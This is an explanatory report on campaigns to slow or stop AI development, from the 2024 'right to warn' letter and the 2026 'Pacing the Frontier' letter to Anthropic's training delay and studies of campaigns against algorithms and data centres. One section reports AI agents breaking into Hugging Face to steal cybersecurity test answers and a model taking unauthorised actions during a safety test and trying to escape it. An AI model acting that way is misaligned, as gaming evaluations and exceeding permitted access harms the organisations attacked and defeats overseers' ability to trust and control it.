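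Employees had no such success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some staff feared that the Israeli military would use the service. After sit-ins at two Google offices in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Nimbus was worth far more than Maven, and Google was probably less afraid of losing staff than in 2018 because it had been cutting jobs since early 2023.

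In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024), and six stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. They wanted AI companies to:

- give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let employees report dangers anonymously to regulators and the public
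- stop retaliating against people who speak out
- tolerate open criticism that reveals no trade secrets

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record. The company had already begun in May to release former employees from promises not to criticise it, after a journalist exposed those promises, so the letter did not cause that change. The companies did not commit to the four principles, but California's SB 53 later legally protected some employees who report serious dangers.

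### One request to the US government

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. AI could then build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and advance faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories wrote that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

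The employees asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said they did not want a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

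The letter did not say what the tools would be. One would have to check that nobody was secretly training a model during a slowdown. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause but said this would be hard because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company or country that cheated could take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison later reported 1,324 signatories. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist.

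| Employer | First-day signatories | Estimated share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Declined to comment |

ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) are the sources for the company responses. Mowshowitz also quotes the estimates of what share of each company's staff signed, which Andrew Trask made from slightly later signature counts and LinkedIn workforce figures. Trask's figure for Google is too high because it divides the number of signatories from all of Google by a workforce about the size of Google DeepMind's. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not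 signed, though some may not have heard of the letter in time.

OpenAI's endorsement was more cautious than Anthropic's. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough.

### Whether a letter signed by bosses is civil society

Employees belong to civil society when they speak for themselves, but Amodei runs Anthropic and can speak for the company. Altman told reporters the day after the letter's publication that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also repeated a request that Anthropic had made in June. The Maven protesters opposed their employer, whereas 863 of the first 1,134 signatories (76%) worked for the two companies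 that endorsed the letter within hours.

Those people took little risk by signing, but Meta employees took more. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described this as a split within one company. The 267 people who signed anonymously presumably had some reason to hide their names.

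The letter was therefore partly a campaign by employees and partly lobbying by their companies. Executives had signed warnings before, including a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leaders from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, as Time reported. The ordinary employees who signed in 2026 added evidence that many of the people doing the work shared the concern. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government.

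### The break-ins and the summer pauses

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test the company was using to evaluate them. In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

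OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon asked whether this was a "success story" for the letter, and added that next time companies should act before losing control of their agents.

The break-ins better explain the pauses. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause, and he was already talking about the pause by the day after the letter came out. Anthropic linked its pause to its own incidents. Both companies used the time for repairs that the incidents had made urgent. OpenAI installed monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape from tests, and cut most of its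 computing clusters' outgoing internet connections.

The letter may still have made the pauses easier, although neither company waited for the others to promise anything. A company that stops training fears that its rivals will get ahead, and it has less reason to fear this when those rivals' chief scientists have just signed the same warning.

The pauses did not last long. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that companies needed a predictable slowdown that outsiders could verify, rather than case-by-case decisions.

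### A resignation and the first essay

On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter as an Anthropic employee, publicly resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to be as careful.

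Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

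These statements were unusual because both men kept their jobs. Employees had previously tended to criticise their company's safety record as they left. The statements contained no secret test results, but they made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which took its title and central idea from the employees' letter and linked to it. He argued for slowing down because AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the start of summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

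Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that:

- every frontier company should give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's
- companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress
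- democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately. The evaluators would be able to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

The essay came five days after Coxon's resignation, but the resignation probably did not prompt it. Around the start of September, Anthropic had already mentioned its employees' letter and said it would explain "in the coming weeks" how it planned to contribute to pacing. The letter is therefore more likely than the resignation to have influenced the essay, but Amodei had signed the letter himself, which makes its influence harder to judge.

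### The measures of 30 November

Pressure on Anthropic grew during the autumn. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Five days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was outgrowing people's ability to control it.

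On 30 November Amodei published his second essay. It set out a plan for legislation and several things Anthropic was doing voluntarily, which Rojas (2026) lists in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along.
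- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse.
- It limited the use of one frontier model inside the company until staff had tested it further.
- It would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making AI more capable.
- It was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

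Customers kept all the models they already had, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier. The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He denied that a safety or security incident had caused it and called it a voluntary move to "a higher standard of safety". Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, but the company did not confirm them and some experts doubted them.

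He still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI would do great good (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also believed people could build powerful AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

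Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was a slight underestimate.

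The estimate of two or three days is only about 5% to 7% of Anthropic's six-week delay because research continues in the meantime. If the company's researchers spend those weeks finding better training methods, the model they start training in January will be more capable than the one they would have started in November.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every model that advances the frontier. If Anthropic kept to it while AI increasingly sped up its own development, the AI Futures Project expected it to delay the complete automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimated that such a law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain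 because nobody has seen AI automate its own development.

The delay is also meant to allow time for better security around the model's weights, a benefit that counting days leaves out. Better security would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date, because the model would be harder to steal. It is unclear whether six weeks is enough to put that security in place, and Anthropic has left itself room to extend the delay.

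Some readers wondered whether the pause was a real sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Coxon's resignation makes it more believable that an employee would do so, and the embedded evaluators could also check.

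### Self-interest, and why the signatories did not simply stop

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories had already argued that any company slowing down alone would put itself at a competitive disadvantage. One commenter on Amodei's delay gave a numerical example. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if their company leads the race, but only 60% if a rival does. They would then expect stopping alone to make the world less safe.

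The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and people at every company are tempted to believe that about themselves. Coxon accused Anthropic of using this argument to justify racing. The leaders could also repeat it at any level of danger, as long as they thought a rival would be worse. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had already removed the explicit references to pausing from its safety framework.

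Anthropic's delay is a partial answer to Sinofsky, since it shows that one company can slow down a little without an agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

Other critics suspected that large companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller ones. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive". A permanent limit on the pace of progress could protect whichever company was ahead when it began. But the letter did not propose a particular rule, and a limit that applied only to the most advanced models would restrict the signatories' own employers first. Many signatories also own shares in their companies, but it is unclear how this would influence them. A slowdown could reduce the value of the shares, or it could reassure investors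 and regulators before a stock listing.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the opposite complaint, that the letter was too mild. He said that if engineers thought a bridge had even a small chance of destroying civilisation, nobody would introduce it by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought that stronger wording would have lost it many important signatures. Later posts by Hubinger and Marks support Mowshowitz to some extent. Both were much blunter than the letter, so its mildness was not a reliable guide to what its supporters believed.

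### How much credit the employees deserve

The letter's only request was to the US government, and little of what followed answered it directly. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which could help the countries coordinate but would provide no way to verify that anyone had slowed down. The White House later published an Accord on Super Intelligence which, according to Amodei, recommended embedded evaluators or similar measures for the whole industry. Altman had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and the break-ins had alarmed politicians independently of the letter.

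The summer's training pauses were short and were caused more by the break-ins than by the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have paused even without the letter, because they needed to find out why their agents had attacked other organisations.

There is a stronger case that the employees influenced Anthropic's decision to embed evaluators. Anthropic referred to their letter when it promised to do more, and then gave outsiders lasting access that the incidents alone did not require. The evaluators had started work by late November. But the company had asked for a way to pause before its employees did, and its chief executive signed the letter, so he was partly responding to a campaign he had joined.

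Amodei did not credit employees with the November delay, and he said no incident had caused it. Mills's report on employees' fears appeared only six days before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic had planned to start training in November, so the company may have decided to wait before the report came out. Resignations and criticism from safety researchers are more plausible causes, because they had been building for months and Anthropic relies on its reputation for safety to recruit. If they contributed, the employees who left or spoke out under their own names probably had more effect than the letter, which did not ask any company to slow down.

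## What studies of many campaigns have found

Critics got Meta to take down Galactica's website within three days, but companies did not pause training when people asked them to in 2023. A few famous cases like these are not enough to show which differences between campaigns mattered. Four research teams have looked for patterns in larger collections of cases. They mostly studied narrow tools, such as software that recognises faces or sets how much home care a disabled person receives.

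### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 systems, 32 of them in policing and law and 12 dealing with welfare benefits or fraud.

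Governments stopped 31 of these systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. In the other 18 cases they banned or suspended a technology in advance. Many of these bans concerned facial recognition, and some of the police forces affected may already have tried it.

Most of the cancellations had more than one cause. Redden and colleagues recorded 147 causes across ten categories, or about 2.4 per system. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 cancellations, criticism or protest by civil society to 26 (43%), critical news coverage to 24 and legal action to 19. Civil society did not necessarily cause any of the 26 alone. The 43% figure could also be too low, because some of civil society's influence appears under other categories. For example, the team counted bans passed by nine city councils as legal action, although civil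 society groups had campaigned for years beforehand.

Criticism often took a long time to work. Australia's automated debt-collection system, Robodebt, wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money. It ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm's use

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, included campaigns that failed. They studied 40 systems that critics wanted organisations to abandon, 16 of them outside the United States. By the end of 2023, organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 in at least one place. The team divided the typical campaign into six phases, though a campaign can skip or repeat some of them:

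- Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm.
- Diagnosis: critics test the system or obtain documents about its design.
- Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
- Dialogue: the system's owner answers them, in public or in court.
- Decision: the owner or a higher authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system.
- Death: the owner phases the system out, and people it harmed may seek redress.

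A campaign can move through the later phases quickly. Oregon's child welfare agency had used a tool for about four years to screen reports of abuse when the Associated Press reported on the racial bias of such tools. A US senator contacted the agency, and about two weeks after the story appeared, the agency decided to drop the tool.

Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that affected whether and how fast owners abandoned a system. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than tools that organisations used on people who might not know about them. A stand-alone product was easier to give up than one that other systems depended on. Abandonment was also more likely or faster if the owner had announced the system before using it, if outsiders could test it, if the criticism got wide publicity and if lawmakers were willing to act. The last factor was the owner's purpose, because critics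 could attack a system more effectively when its owner had openly said it was meant to cut care budgets or raise rents.

The time it took to stop a system varied widely in the team's *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*. The owners of all four chatbots in the database, including Galactica, withdrew the chatbot or its public demonstration within a month of the first criticism. Courts stopped six systems, and five of those cases took more than a year. The sixth system, which used facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, stopped within a month, but the operator soon introduced a replacement that it said was legal.

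Chatbots differ from the other systems in several ways. Anyone can test them, their failures make good news stories, and a company can switch them off without retraining hundreds of staff. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The 24 abandoned systems also include Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which provides no evidence about campaigning because Amazon had scrapped it before the public heard of it.

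Some products stayed on the market after a customer dropped them. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen, the company changed its name and kept selling the software to other cities.

### How institutions resist

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, focused more on how organisations respond to their critics. They collected 87 candidate cases and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. The cases include disputes over a school-grading algorithm and Google's Maven and Nimbus contracts, as well as the 2023 pause letter.

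The challengers fell into four groups. People harmed by a system usually complained or sued afterwards. Public-interest groups supported them or acted for a wider population. Unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before any harm had occurred. The fourth group was regulators, whom the team counted as challengers when they could not enforce their decisions.

The organisations resisted in six ways:

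| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a user of lying about its chatbot's advice |
| Limit who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, said an Illinois law did not cover a New York firm |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called Britain's exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
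| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for disability care budgets a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse workers while appealing against a fine |

Several of these defences failed. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer, and the charity shut down its chatbot. But answering even a bad argument can take challengers months of work, which is easier for an organisation with lawyers than for a disabled person whose care it has cut.

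### What affected the outcome

Pi and colleagues identified five factors that repeatedly affected the results:

- whether people could see the harm and trace it to one organisation
- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted publicity
- what it would cost the organisation to give way, and whether it had a workable alternative
- whether an authority could enforce a decision
- how the challengers defined the problem

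Two disputes over data show that enforcement matters. Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion over pirated books because an American court could have made it pay damages. European data protection authorities fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million over its use of people's photographs, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe.

Redefining the problem helped people in Idaho challenge cuts to their care budgets. The state would not reveal how its formula set the budgets, so they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. This meant they did not have to prove a fault in a formula they could not see. They won a settlement in 2017, but in March 2025 a judge held the state's health department in contempt because it still had not carried out the agreement. Johnson's team had recorded the system as abandoned in 2016,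 so whether a campaign counts as a success can depend on when researchers stop following it.

Pi's team sorted the results of disputes into four levels: people received money or had a decision reversed, an organisation repaired or withdrew a system, policy or law changed more widely, or the dispute produced little or nothing. A dispute could have results at several levels, and a company sometimes changed its policy without compensating anybody.

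Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, but not all of these were victories. The team did not credit two of them, the pause letter and the 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic, with any substantive change.

### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after a last conversation with one of them. His mother sued the company that October. More families sued in December, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. Public-interest groups coordinated several of the lawsuits, which made the deaths and injuries look like a pattern instead of isolated tragedies.

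The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech and not a product it could be liable for. In 2025 a judge rejected parts of its request to dismiss the case. The company changed some policies in July and announced in October that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November.

Most of the five factors favoured the families. They could trace the alleged harm to one company, and courts and state officials had power over it. The company had a fairly cheap alternative, since it could check users' ages and keep serving adults. It acted before any of the families' lawsuits had been resolved, so no court forced it to. Outside pressure is the most likely explanation, but the lawsuits, the investigation and the press coverage overlapped too much to separate their effects.

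### A data centre in Peculiar, Missouri

In early 2024, residents of the small town of Peculiar learned that Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data centre there. Their elected representatives had signed confidentiality agreements and could tell them little about it. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, shared her campaign materials with the residents. In October 2024 the town's board removed data centres from the list of permitted land uses, which ended the project.

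Pi and colleagues found that campaigns about future harm often struggled, and they argued that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. The campaign against Character.AI began after a child had died. Peculiar is a partial exception to the findings. Nothing had yet gone wrong there, so residents had little harm to point to, but the developer needed permission from a board that they elected.

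The two victories also differed in reach. Character.AI changed its service for all minors, while Peculiar's board controlled only the land in Peculiar.

### What stopping one site does to computing capacity

Many other towns have since opposed data centres. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833, across 49 US states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

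*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 30 November 2026) gives the latest figure, an estimated $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter. This may not be comparable with the earlier totals, which include delays. Developers can also cancel projects because they cannot get enough electricity or money, so local opposition may not have caused all of the cancellations.

These sums don't measure lost computing capacity, because total capacity ends up the same if a developer builds the same data centre in another town. If a developer can try ten towns and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The developer needs only one town to agree. Similarly, a model can spread once a single developer publishes it.

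Moving still takes time, and if a one-gigawatt data centre opens nine months late, the world loses three-quarters of a gigawatt-year of computing. But a company short of capacity can also prioritise its most advanced model and cut other work, so a 5% loss of capacity may slow frontier training by less than 5%.

Opponents could have a larger effect by blocking many sites at once. In early 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting a ban. Later that year, New York launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres, and Cleveland approved a temporary pause, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Developers can still go to other states or abroad, but each moratorium leaves them fewer places to build.

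Residents and their allies mainly object to the effects on electricity bills, water and land, so most of these campaigns are not about who may use powerful AI. Many of the campaigners would presumably be satisfied if the developer went elsewhere.

### What an incident database counts

Pi's and Johnson's teams found cases through the AI Incident Database, a public website that records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event into one numbered incident.

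The number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. One incident in the database covers a pregnant woman whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Another covers Workday's hiring software, which allegedly discriminated against applicants at many companies. A rise in incidents could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it or that more journalists are writing about it.

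The database misses harm that victims do not notice or report, and disputes settled before the press hears of them. Johnson's team, which searched mainly in English, found that most of the cases in such databases came from the United States. Because the entries describe harm rather than campaigns, Pi's team looked for campaigns by searching for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue". The search produced 296 results but would have missed any campaign described in other terms.

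### Reasons that never reach the news

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compared public records with what developers reported. The public records came from AIAAIC, a crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved a system that an organisation had abandoned. In 77 of those cases (85%), the organisation had released the system before abandoning it.

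They also surveyed people who design, build or manage AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, mostly before release, and five that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned.

| Reason | Incident records (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback from stakeholders | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
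| Law and regulation | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems during development | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, staff or computing | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

Counts for some incident categories differ slightly elsewhere in Chappidi and Singh's paper, but the pattern is the same. Judging by public cases, organisations seem to abandon AI mainly because it is unethical, while developers more often reported that it did not work, cost too much or no longer suited the organisation.

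The timing of the decision explains only part of this difference. People submit incidents to AIAAIC because something harmful or controversial has happened, so ethical concerns are bound to be common there. The survey was very small, and its respondents, who were volunteers from professional networks, may not have known about every complaint that reached their managers. Feedback from stakeholders was about equally common in both groups, but that category includes customers and employees as well as campaigners.

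An organisation that withdraws a model may also have reasons it does not mention. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, produced misinformation. When the university withdrew it, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Chappidi and Singh suggest that critics could appeal to this concern about money by pointing out what a lawsuit or a late withdrawal would cost.

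### Why the success rates are unreliable

Johnson's 24 abandoned systems do not show that 60% of campaigns succeed, because journalists prefer to cover victories, which makes successes easier for researchers to find. Suppose 40 of 200 campaigns (20%) succeed, and researchers find 30 of the successes but only 20 of the 160 failures. Successes would then make up 60% of the campaigns they found (30 of 50), three times the true rate.

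Studies can also undercount successes. If a company quietly changes a product after a private meeting, researchers will probably record no success or miss the dispute altogether. Johnson's team describes a Zoom user whose post about the program's trouble with darker skin went viral. Zoom invited him to a call, and he came away convinced that the company took the problem seriously, but the public never learned what it had promised.

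Redden's study of 61 systems has a different weakness, because it includes only systems that governments had paused or cancelled. Civil society had criticised 43% of them, but without a comparison group of systems that stayed in use, we can't tell whether criticism is associated with cancellation. The association would be strong if civil society had criticised only 5% of the systems that stayed in use, but there would be none if it had criticised 43% of those too.

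Johnson's and Pi's teams included failures, but they chose cases for variety and good documentation, not at random. Their findings about what helps a campaign are careful interpretations of case histories, not measured effects. The two studies are also not independent. At least 16 of Pi's 43 disputes concern systems that are also among Johnson's 40, so their shared conclusion that publicity helps is based partly on the same events.

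### Which findings apply to frontier models

The finding about visible, traceable harm should also apply to AI, at least for models that the public can use. Anyone can test a chatbot and publish a screenshot, and Grok's images spread on a platform that its maker controlled. But ordinary users cannot check whether an unreleased model can design a weapon or attack a power grid. To assess those risks, outsiders need expert testers with access to the model or information from employees.

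Enforcement should matter at least as much for frontier developers as for benefit agencies, because developers have more money at stake. The Idaho case also suggests that after anyone wins a promise from an AI company, somebody has to keep checking whether the company carries it out.

The role of easy alternatives makes the record less encouraging for people who want to halt frontier AI. British exam boards could replace an algorithm with teachers' grades in a few days, but a company whose business depends on its next model has no comparable substitute. A campaign against training that model therefore asks for far more than most campaigns in these collections did.

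Johnson's six phases may fit frontier models poorly, and Johnson and colleagues give a similar warning about recent general-purpose systems. A campaign that begins when people discover harm can still get a hosted model withdrawn, but it comes too late for a model whose weights are already public. The advance bans in these studies offer limited help, because all the bans that Johnson's team identified restricted the use of a technology, not its development. A city that forbids its police to use a model cannot stop a company elsewhere from publishing the weights.

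These researchers also focused on people who opposed a system or wanted to change it. They did not study campaigns to keep a system, like the one for GPT-4o, so the finding that consumer products are withdrawn quickly may not hold for a model that many users like.
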